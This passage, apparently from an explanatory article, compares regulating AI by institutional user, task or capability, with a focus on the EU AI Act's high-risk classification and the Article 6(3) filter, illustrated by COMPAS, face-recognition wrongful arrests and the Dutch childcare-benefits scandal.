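# Regulating AI by institutional user, by task or by capability

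## Three ways to decide which AI uses get strict rules

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort it into risk tiers, which are legal categories that attach stricter or lighter duties to an AI system, a model or a use. The best-known tiers are in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists four levels: banned practices such as social scoring, "high-risk" uses such as CV-sorting software that must meet strict requirements, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. The United States government grades the AI that its own agencies use, and China's regulators have concentrated on services open to the public.

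Lawmakers have three main ways to assign AI uses to regulatory tiers. User-based classification assigns the tier by the institution that uses the system, or on whose behalf someone uses it, such as a court or a police force. Task-based classification goes by the job the system does or the decision it contributes to, whoever the user is, so scoring a loan application is in the same tier at a large bank and at a small charity. Capability-based classification goes by what a model can do, regardless of how it is used. Regulators usually estimate capability from tests or from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

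Actual laws mix the three approaches. For example, Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, note that the Act's ban on live facial recognition covers only real-time identification in public spaces for law enforcement. If a private company uses the system instead of the police, or the police use it to search old footage, the system is classed as high-risk rather than banned. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the whole Act a hybrid, largely focused on product safety.

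Other criteria exist too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four things a threshold for large models can be based on: the developer's size (its number of employees), the cost of training, the model's test results (such as its skill at finding software vulnerabilities) and its impact (such as its number of commercial users). The report recommends choosing the one that matches the aim of the rule. A headcount threshold, for example, spares small firms a burden but doesn't measure how dangerous their models are.

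A party's duties also depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. For example, the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page classes the developer of a CV-screening tool as a provider and a bank that screens applicants with it as a deployer. Someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional activity is neither, so they have none of a deployer's duties.

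The same article also defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. It defines a general-purpose AI system as a product built on such a model that can itself serve many purposes. A chatbot is the usual example. Who has which obligations depends on the distinction between model and system, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that an unclear distinction leads to misallocated obligations, duplicate compliance work and gaps in enforcement. The paper proposes using "model" only for the trained parameters and their architecture.

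### One model, four users

Four people might use the same chatbot, built on one large language model, in connection with an eviction dispute. The judge asks it to summarise the file and set out the relevant precedents. The tenant's lawyer asks it to find helpful cases and draft a brief. A police officer called to a disturbance at the flat asks it to turn rough notes into a report. A neighbour who has read about the case, and is having trouble with her own landlord, asks it whether she must leave by Friday.

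A user-based rule puts the judge and the officer in the strict tier, but not the lawyer or the neighbour. A task-based rule puts legal research in the same tier whoever does it, and reserves the strict tier for uses that inform a decision about someone's home or liberty. A capability-based rule treats all four people alike because they use the same model.

Each answer has a drawback. A purely user-based rule is over-inclusive because it burdens harmless uses, such as the judge having AI fix the grammar in a retirement speech. It is also under-inclusive because it covers only institutions, so it misses the neighbour, who may get a wrong answer and lose her home without contesting it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds both faults in the EU's process-and-standards approach.

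### Hazard, risk and expected harm

Judging whether a tier is in the right place requires some account of harm, and it helps to separate hazard from risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm. PreventionWeb's *Hazard* page, a United Nations reference on disasters, defines it as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury or damage. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, which is how the AI Act defines it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes writers on AI for often using the two terms interchangeably.

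Ragnar Lofstedt's *Risk versus hazard* uses the case of BPA, a chemical in some plastics, to describe a debate among European agencies over whether to regulate a substance for its potential to cause harm (hazard) or for the likelihood and severity of that harm (risk). Lofstedt adds that the approaches are not mutually exclusive, since nobody can assess a risk without first understanding the hazard. AI tiers divide along a similar line. A capability threshold is close to hazard classification because it responds to what a model could do before anyone has done it. User and task tiers are closer to risk regulation, but they are only rough stand-ins for measuring risk. For example, a legislator who singles out courts is assuming that errors there are severe.

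For disasters, PreventionWeb treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A similar product works for the ordinary mistakes of AI tools:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of error × chance the error goes uncorrected × severity

"Expected" means the statistical average over many uses. Severity is the typical harm from an uncaught error, so an analyst would calculate the product separately for each kind of use and add the results.

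The third factor is the person who acts on an AI tool's score or draft. Boine and Rolnick (2023) argue in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that much of the harm can come from that person. Their example is COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Some judges and probation officers treated its scores as scientific predictions about an individual, but a score describes at most how a group of similar people tends to behave. Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias. A court with careful clerks and an opposing lawyer may catch most errors, but a tenant using a chatbot alone has no one else to catch them.

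As a hypothetical example, suppose the judges of one court ask a model for 1,000 case summaries a year, 2 in 100 contain a serious mistake, and staff catch nine of every ten mistakes. Two mistakes get through. If the public asks the same model a million legal questions, with the same error rate, and half of the mistakes go uncorrected, 10,000 get through. The court is the larger source of expected harm only if one of its uncaught mistakes does more than 5,000 times the damage of an uncaught mistake in an answer to the public, which it might in a criminal case. Neither the institution's power nor the number of users is enough to determine which use is riskier.

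Harm to rights is one of two kinds of harm that fit the formula poorly. Kaminski and Selbst argue that a quantitative framework can work well for physical safety and badly for human rights, although the AI Act puts health, safety and fundamental rights under a single scheme. It is hard to measure a loss of privacy and a broken leg on the same scale. Severity in the formula is therefore often a judgement, and putting a number on it can make it look more reliable than it is.

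The other is rare, catastrophic misuse. A model that gives competent help with a cyberattack has made no error in the ordinary sense, so there is no error rate to enter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates misuse from malfunction largely for this reason. Past records don't help much either. PreventionWeb notes that the most intense natural hazards recur so seldom that historical records give a false picture of them, and the record for AI is far shorter than the one for earthquakes. The estimate of harm therefore depends almost entirely on a guess about how likely an attack is. If an attack would harm ten million people, a yearly chance of one in a million gives an average of ten victims a year, and a chance of one in a thousand gives ten thousand.

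Misuse at scale is also the main argument for regulating models as well as uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under purely use-based law, the police would pursue each fraud, and the model's developer might face no consequences. The paper still predicts that enforcement after the fact will remain the primary means of policing illegal conduct with AI, so the example is a stronger argument for adding a rule for developers than for replacing the other rules.

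### Where sorting by purpose comes from

The EU's AI Act grades AI by its purpose, an approach that is older than the AI it now covers. The core of the Act belongs to the New Legislative Framework, a set of product-safety laws from 2008 that also governs toys and medical devices. Under this framework, a manufacturer shows that its product meets the legal requirements, puts the CE mark on it and sells it across the single market, and national authorities then monitor it for problems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the word "product" in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation now includes every AI system within the Act's scope.

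Product-safety rules depend on what a product is for. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that engineers use to drain or reinforce ground. A manufacturer must meet one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams. Purpose also matters elsewhere in consumer law. A French court once cancelled the sale of a pony that would have suited most buyers, because it stood two centimetres taller than advertised and the buyer wanted it for competitions with a height limit.

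The AI Act adopts the idea as "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider's description therefore affects whether a system counts as high-risk. In the drafts that Boine and Rolnick studied, testing also did not have to go beyond what that purpose required.

This was sensible for narrow software. Researchers writing for Brookings in January 2024 gave the example of a model that helps a lender decide on loans. It has fixed inputs and predicts one thing, and nobody would ask it for medical advice, so an auditor knows where to look for harm. This is less clear with general-purpose models, because their uses within a single context can cause different harms. In hiring, for example, an employer can have one rate applications or summarise interviewers' notes, while applicants use it for their cover letters and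 former managers use it for their references.

The European Commission set out its approach in a white paper in February 2020, when the debate was largely about bias in tools such as COMPAS. That June, the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular intended purpose. The Commission still followed the white paper when it proposed the Act in April 2021, and the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led lawmakers to add rules for general-purpose AI to a nearly finished text. Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as assuming that one actor develops AI and another uses it "for a particular purpose", and they say this assumption fails for general-purpose systems. In an experiment that Boine and Rolnick mention, researchers got a large language model to reproduce COMPAS's predictions of reoffending, a use that a stated purpose would not have revealed. The developer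 also cannot foresee everything its customers will do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that it probably cannot predict how a bank's use of its model in Frankfurt will create different risks from a bank's use in London.

The lawmakers kept purpose as the main basis for regulating AI systems and graded general-purpose models separately. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating "AI systems according to the risks they pose" and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

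Intended purpose has remained the main test since then, with one exception. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of 8 July 2026, narrows what counts as a safety component, one of the routes into the high-risk tier. An AI system now performs a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. The exception is the law's new ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers decided that providers could too easily evade a ban based only on stated purpose. The ban therefore also applies when such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of a system, even if unintended, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it.

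American and Chinese officials chose other starting points. The US government's 2025 memo on AI in federal agencies begins with the user, then classifies uses as "high-impact" based on what the AI's output decides. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, apply to services that reach the public, and a 2026 draft adds more criteria.

| Instrument | Date | Sorting rule |
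|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for AI systems | In force August 2024, amended July 2026 | Task, in places combined with user |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Applicable since August 2025 | Capability |
| US memo on federal agencies' use of AI | April 2025 | User, then task |
| China's interim measures on generative AI services | August 2023 | Reach to the public |
| China's draft rules | 2026 | Reach to the public, task and capability |

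## Why courts and police are singled out

Courts and police have powers that private organisations almost never have. A judge can send a defendant to prison, and police officers can arrest people and search their homes. The main argument for user-based classification starts from this coercive power, which raises the severity term in the expected-harm formula. If software that predicts which defendants are dangerous is wrong as often as software that recommends shoes, its errors do more harm, because they keep people in jail who should be at home rather than wasting shoppers' money.

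Mistakes by these institutions are also harder to correct. Someone who thinks a bank's software has misjudged her can apply to another bank, but a suspect can't choose another police force. He may not even know that software played a part. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, summarises a Washington Post investigation that found people who were unaware that face recognition had contributed to their arrest. The Ohio branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which filed a brief in a Cleveland murder case, says the police hid their reliance on face recognition from the judge when they applied for a warrant to search the home of a man named Tolbert. The trial judge suppressed the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed.

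Public bodies also owe duties that private firms mostly don't. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches and seizures by the government, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect liberty and provide fair trials. Testing and record-keeping rules for police software can help a state meet these duties, because they give defendants test results and records to examine.

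Courts and police are also arguably easier to regulate in practice, because a country has a limited number of them, they have public budgets, and it's rarely in doubt whether a body is a court. By contrast, a regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot's answer influenced a hiring decision has to find out what happened inside a private firm.

### The reasons in the AI Act

EU lawmakers gave similar reasons in the AI Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and explain them but impose no duties. The recital on police, *Recital 59 High-risk AI systems in law enforcement* (ai-act-law.eu), refers to "a significant degree of power imbalance" and to the possibility of surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty. It adds that a system with poor training data or inadequate testing may single people out unjustly. If a system is opaque or badly documented, a suspect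 may also struggle to use the right to a fair trial and the presumption of innocence.

Recital 60 extends the argument to migration, asylum and border control, where the people affected are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions. Recital 61 deals with courts and lists bias, error and opacity as risks, out of concern for the rule of law, individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial. AI may support a judge, but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". The lawmakers left out purely ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff.

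Power imbalance explains only part of the police category. The *Law Enforcement* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk repeats that reason, but one of its examples is domestic violence risk assessment, which estimates how likely someone is to become a victim. If the estimate is too low, the harm comes from the police doing too little. The better explanation for covering such a system is that a person in danger has nobody else to call.

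### COMPAS and the dispute over fairness

The best-known evidence on AI in criminal justice is about COMPAS, the reoffending score, and dates from 2016, long before courts had chatbots. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, uses the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched names and birth dates to criminal records and generally counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

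The comparison of errors used two years of records for 7,214 people. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend who had a score of 5 or more (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who reoffended who had a score below 5 (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scored 5 or more who reoffended (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |
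| Share of the whole group who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, pointed to the third row and answered that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups. Both were reading the data correctly. Statisticians soon showed that the measures are tied together:

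false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a score had a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both groups. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the false positive rates would still be about 45% and 28%. As long as the base rates differ, no imperfect score can equalise all three measures, so somebody has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept. The base rates are also open to dispute, because they are measured by arrests, and police may arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct.

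*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had wrongly kept some reoffenders in its two-year sample. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted the predictive values, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates at the centre of the dispute.

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than ordinary people. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants from the Broward data. Individuals were right about 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS about 65%. The majority answer of 20 people judging the same defendant was right 67% of the time. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, a group from the US court system and several universities, argued that these results favoured COMPAS because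 it beat the typical individual and roughly equalled a group of 20.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and got nearly the same result under the original conditions, but the algorithms beat the humans on three other datasets. The claim that a risk score is no better than a guess from the public therefore holds only under particular conditions.

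None of this makes COMPAS worse than an unaided judge, and on its own it would be a weak argument for strict rules. A stronger argument is that the score was wrong about roughly one defendant in three, and those defendants could neither refuse nor check it. ProPublica reported that Northpointe treated the calculations as proprietary and kept them secret. But COMPAS supports a task-based rule as well as it supports one aimed at courts, because a rule for software that predicts reoffending would cover it whether a court, a private probation company or a charity used it.

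### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Face recognition shows more clearly what coercive power adds, because the same kind of false match that lets a stranger unlock someone's phone can put an innocent person in jail. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a press release of 10 June, counts 15 people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after police relied on a false match. It names ten states. The ACLU represents the plaintiff, Robert Dillon, so it isn't a neutral party, but in April two of its staff, Yu and Wessler, had published names, places and dates for the first 14 cases.

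The ACLU's count leaves out at least one case. A Kentucky detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent check, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank. Kentucky isn't one of the ACLU's ten states, so his case brings the total to at least 16. Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives "at least nine" as of March 2026. Police don't always disclose a match, so any count may be incomplete. There is also no reliable total of searches, so these counts are little help in estimating how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

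The cases do show how an error survives the checks that should catch it. Face-recognition software looks for similar faces in a database. Suppose police search 10 million faces with software that wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. They will get about ten innocent lookalikes, whether or not the culprit is in the database. An officer picks one and puts the photo in a lineup beside people chosen without regard to the match. The witness reasonably chooses the face that most resembles the culprit. The lineup doesn't independently confirm the match, though it appears to, because the software has already selected the suspect for resemblance. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed a lineup of this kind.

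Dillon's was one of them. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy images of a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, and a restaurant worker then picked Dillon from a lineup. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. According to the ACLU, the police didn't tell the court that another employee had called the suspect a regular, or that a search of licence-plate readers had not found Dillon's car nearby.

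Better software would help but may not solve this problem. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that most of the people wrongly arrested were Black, while the top-ranked algorithms in US government tests now show very small differences between groups. A more accurate algorithm returns fewer innocent people, but those it does return probably look even more like the culprit, so a witness is more likely to misidentify them.

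Much of the fault is human. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) links a string of such arrests to a lack of investigative rigour as well as to the technology. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026) discusses police use of AI partly in terms of "cognitive surrender", the habit of letting a machine's answer replace one's own judgement. A written policy may not prevent this. The complaint in Osorio's lawsuit cites a policy at the detective's own department that treats face recognition only as a source of leads.

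A single error by police or courts can do severe harm. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Angela Lipps also spent six months in jail, after US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

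Some American lawmakers have responded with rules that depend on the user. Yu and Wessler report that more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using face recognition, while a shop or a phone maker may still be free to use it. Detroit's rule is narrower. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, another of the 14, its officers may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo lineup. This makes it harder for a doubtful match to lead to an arrest, but still lets police use the software for leads that they then investigate.

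### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The largest of these disasters by number of victims involved the Dutch tax administration rather than a court or police force. The administration pays parents a childcare benefit, and from 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications staff should check for errors and fraud. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff who received a flagged file did not learn why the model had flagged it.

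The outcome depended more on law and policy than on software. Officials often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Tens of thousands of parents faced demands, many for tens of thousands of euros, and families lost homes, jobs and marriages. Parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years before changing course in 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

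The model was only one cause of this harm. Investigators also targeted groups of parents by hand, and the harsh recovery rules would have hurt anyone whose file they opened, but the model influenced whose files they opened. The case strongly supports the general claim that the state can do great damage with a modest scoring tool, since the parents had no other benefits office to turn to, but it gives little support for singling out courts and police. The AI Act covers decisions about public benefits under a separate entry, and Recital 59 specifies that systems for administrative proceedings by tax authorities do not count as law-enforcement systems.

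### Does the argument cover every tool?

A police force uses software to plan shifts, order fuel and pay salaries. Coercive power makes an error in such software no worse than the same error in a hospital or a supermarket. The power matters only if the software's output can reach a decision about somebody, so severity is better written as

severity = chance that the error reaches a coercive decision × harm done by that decision

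The first factor is close to zero for a payroll program and close to one for a face match in a warrant application. A rule that puts everything an institution uses in the same tier treats the two alike. An agency may then drop useful clerical software to avoid the paperwork, or give that software the attention the warrant application needed.

A defender of broad tiers can answer that the first factor is hard to judge in advance. Translation software looks clerical until an officer uses it to interview a suspect, and a program that sorts emergency calls affects who gets help and when. An institution that wants to avoid scrutiny also has a reason to describe its tools as clerical. These are good reasons to presume that a police tool is high-risk until the force shows otherwise, but they don't justify keeping the payroll program in the strict tier after the force has shown that its output affects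 nobody's liberty. EU lawmakers accepted this when they excluded ancillary court work from the strict tier.

The other difficulty is that private organisations also make life-changing decisions. An employer can end a career, a bank can refuse the loan that would save a business, and a landlord's screening software can leave a family without a home. For many people, any of these would be worse than a night in a cell. People may also have little freedom to go elsewhere. If most landlords in a city use the same screening software, a tenant it wrongly rejects once will be rejected nearly everywhere.

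The usual reason for singling out courts and police is that the state's power differs in kind. A landlord generally needs a court order to evict a tenant, and a bank needs legal authority to seize a house. Private decisions that involve force therefore pass through public institutions, and nobody is left to correct an error by the last institution in the chain. The state also acts in the name of the people it punishes, so it owes them reasons that a shop doesn't owe a customer. This argument is convincing for arrest, imprisonment and search, but less so for a refused job or loan, which does harm without force and may never come before a court.

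Constitutional duties can also be an argument against singling out courts and police. If the police already answer to the Constitution, perhaps new rules would do more good in the private sector, where a victim may have no comparable claim. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the federal judge in Osorio's case held in November that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which often shields American officials from such lawsuits. But the ruling came about two years after the arrest, and it only allows the suit to continue. Rules that apply before an arrest can spare someone jail time, which damages can't undo.

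Even so, the user's identity can be the wrong basis for such rules. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent an image of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face-recognition search and sent back her name, which the bank passed to the police. Detectives in two of the three counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her. A rule for face-recognition systems operated by police forces might have missed that search. A rule requiring officers to corroborate any identification and find out how it was made before seeking a warrant would have covered it, whoever owned the software.

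## The European Union: sorting by authority and task together

The EU's AI Act classifies police, border and court software by both user and task. Such a system is high-risk only if its provider intends it for a task on the Act's list and for the authority that the list names. This excludes a police payroll program, whose task is not listed, and a law firm's research tool, whose user is not a listed authority.

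The rules are in Article 6(2) of the Act and in Annex III, the list it refers to. They cover stand-alone software. AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, enters the high-risk tier through Article 6(1) instead, regardless of who uses it.

The fullest guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The part on Annex III runs to 147 pages, much of it worked examples. The guidelines were originally due on 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, the Commission later extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. That version doesn't appear to have come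 out by early December. It won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a law firm's briefing, calls the guidelines a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach, and national regulators will probably follow them.

### Four questions, in order

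Before a provider puts a stand-alone system on the market, it has to work through these questions:

1. Does the system belong to one of eight areas? They are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.
2. Does the system's intended purpose include one of the uses listed under that area?
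3. If the entry names a user, such as a law-enforcement authority, does the provider intend the system for that user or for someone acting on its behalf?
4. Does the system do only minor work of a kind that Article 6(3) exempts, and does it do so without profiling people?

A system is high-risk if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes and the answer to the last is no. In short:

high-risk = listed use AND named user (if the entry has one) AND NOT (exempt work AND no profiling)

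Under the entries that name a user, a system must therefore have that kind of user to fall within the tier, but a purchase by a court or a police force is not enough on its own.

Annex III has 25 entries, and 11 of them name a public authority as the user: one on public benefits, five on law enforcement, four on migration and one on courts. The other 14 can cover anyone's system, and they include credit scoring and AI intended to influence elections. The European Commission notes that whether a system falls under the election entry depends on the provider's stated purpose, regardless of who deploys the system.

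Remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a stranger's face in a database, also has an entry that doesn't specify a user. This matters for cases like Kimberlee Williams's, in which the police may not have run the face search themselves. In the EU, the software used for such a search would normally be high-risk even if a private investigator had run the search without being asked.

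The words "on behalf of" matter more for the entries that name an authority. Without them, a police force could avoid the rules by hiring a contractor to run the software. The European Commission counts a private party as acting on an authority's behalf if the authority has delegated some of its work to that party or asked for its help in a specific case. A firm that acts on its own account doesn't count, even if the law obliges it to act. The Commission's example is an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its duty under EU law to look for money laundering. The firm's results may well end up with the police, but its software isn't high-risk under the law-enforcement heading.

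The Commission doesn't let a provider avoid high-risk status by promising that a person will check the output, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with that status. High-risk status also doesn't make a use lawful. A lie detector for asylum interviews is on the high-risk list, but national law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may still forbid it.

### What Article 6(3) lets out

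Some software matches an entry on the list but has little effect on anyone's case. Article 6(3), which the European Commission calls the filter, lets a provider take a system out of the tier if the system does one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade that each child is applying for
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as tidying the wording of a text
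- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a sudden change in how a teacher grades, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by giving a benefits official the legal provisions that apply to a type of claim.

The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. In its visa example, a tool can scan the documents in each application, convert them to text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, and remain exempt. If it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", it loses the exemption because it is evaluating the evidence. A tool that recommends how to decide a case can't count as preparatory either.

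The four conditions share the idea that an exempt system doesn't materially influence a decision. In terms of the severity formula for coercive power, the filter depends on the chance that an error reaches the decision, not on how much harm the decision can do. A program that files documents in a murder case can therefore be exempt, just like one that files school applications. This is reasonable if the chance is close to zero, but the draft has no separate check on that, so a system that meets one of the conditions leaves the tier even if some risk remains.

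Providers also judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. They must write down their reasoning before they sell the system, register the system in an EU database and hand over the assessment if a regulator asks. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 kept these duties but removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry. An outsider can therefore see that a provider has claimed an exemption, but has to rely on a regulator to find out whether the claim is justified.

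Two rules limit the scope for abuse. One covers systems that a provider has split into harmless-looking parts. The European Commission gives the example of a tool for courts that handle many similar cases. The tool extracts the facts from each claim, finds earlier decisions on similar facts and suggests wording for the judgment. The part that extracts facts could be exempt if a company sold it alone. But because the parts together can influence the judgment, the Commission assesses them as one system and puts the whole tool in the strict tier. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that act together for a high-risk purpose.

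The other rule is that a system that profiles people can't use the filter, however minor its task. Profiling is defined as in EU data-protection law, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it needn't involve any judgement about them. Customs software that rates the risk of a shipping container isn't profiling, because it evaluates goods. Software that looks for odd hiring decisions would normally qualify for the exemption on patterns in past decisions, but loses it if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

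The profiling rule has the most effect in criminal justice, because software that predicts what a person will do nearly always profiles them. The Commission treats reoffending scores in criminal courts and police assessments of domestic violence as profiling. A company selling a product like COMPAS in the EU therefore couldn't argue that its score is only a preparatory step before the judge's decision.

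### Police: defined by function

The five entries under the law-enforcement heading cover AI that assesses someone's risk of becoming a crime victim, serves as a lie detector or similar tool, evaluates the reliability of evidence, assesses the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, or profiles people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes. Each applies only if the provider intends the system for a law-enforcement authority, for someone acting on its behalf, or for an EU body, such as Europol, that supports these authorities.

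Member states differ in what they count as a law-enforcement authority, so the European Commission looks at what a body does, regardless of its name. A body qualifies if its legal tasks are to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties. This includes police, prosecutors, probation services and prisons. It also includes criminal courts, which count as both judicial and law-enforcement authorities. As a result, a reoffending score that a judge uses at sentencing is high-risk under the law-enforcement heading, even though the list has a separate heading for courts.

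A private probation company that does this work for the state would also be covered. A charity that scored its own clients to decide whom to help would probably not be, even if the software and its errors were identical.

The functional definition can also cover some of an authority's work and not the rest. Customs officers who investigate smuggling as a crime are doing law enforcement, so a tool for that work is high-risk if it matches one of the five entries. When the same officers check import duties, they are doing administrative work and the law enforcement heading doesn't apply. The heading also doesn't cover administrative work by tax authorities or by the financial intelligence units that analyse reports of suspected money laundering.

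It isn't always obvious whether a tax case is administrative or criminal, because a tax penalty can be heavy enough to resemble a criminal one. A government can't settle the matter by calling an offence administrative. The EU's Court of Justice has adopted a test from the European Court of Human Rights based on the label in national law, the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A provider that sells one tool to tax offices in several countries may have to consider all three factors before it knows which tier the tool is in.

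The AI Act has a broader exclusion for national security. It doesn't apply to a system that a body uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system to the police and to an intelligence agency, the European Commission considers it high-risk. The company and the police must then meet the requirements, but the agency has none of a deployer's duties.

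#### What stays outside

The Commission gives a long list of police tools that would not generally be high-risk under this heading:

| Tool | Commission's reason |
|---|---|
| Crime maps that predict where burglaries are likely | They score places and not people |
| Gunshot detectors | They respond to sounds |
| Number-plate readers | They identify vehicles |
| Software that links similar crimes into a series | Its forecasts don't concern a particular individual |
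| Cameras that detect running, raised arms or a fighting stance | They don't identify the person |
| Programs for shift planning, accounting and case management | The work is purely administrative |

The entries are mainly for AI that police apply directly to people or that can materially influence a decision. This limit gives the right result for the payroll program and spares police forces a good deal of paperwork.

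This sorting works less well for tools that affect people indirectly. A crime map doesn't score anyone, but it can affect which streets the police patrol and therefore whom they stop. A false alarm from a gunshot detector can send armed officers to a corner where somebody is standing. The European Commission partly acknowledges the problem for number-plate readers, since stored readings can reveal where a driver has been. A tool moves to a different tier once it singles out individuals. If police used a crime map to predict that a particular resident would commit a burglary, the tool would come under the entry on offending, or under the Act's ban on predicting crimes solely from someone's profile or personality.

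The entry on evidence is also narrow. It covers tools that judge whether evidence is trustworthy, such as software that looks for signs of a faked video or forged signature, or that rates an informant's credibility. It leaves out tools that only process evidence, such as those that sharpen images, recover deleted data, translate or transcribe. It also leaves out software that matches the marks on a bullet to a particular gun. The Commission's reason is that this software searches a database by similarity, but so does face recognition, which is high-risk under the biometrics heading. A false match of either kind could send someone to prison. Perhaps the difference is that a firearms examiner usually checks the match, but the draft doesn't make that a condition. The wrongful arrests in the United States also show that a human check may do little to prevent errors.

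The four migration entries follow the same pattern as the police ones. They cover lie detectors, assessments of the risk that a traveller or migrant poses, help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications, and the detection or identification of people, apart from checks on travel documents. Each applies only to systems for the competent public authorities or those acting on their behalf. A tool that estimates queue lengths at a border crossing is not covered. A tool that studies old cases for patterns of document fraud is covered only when officials use those patterns to pick out named travellers.

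### Courts: where searching becomes interpreting

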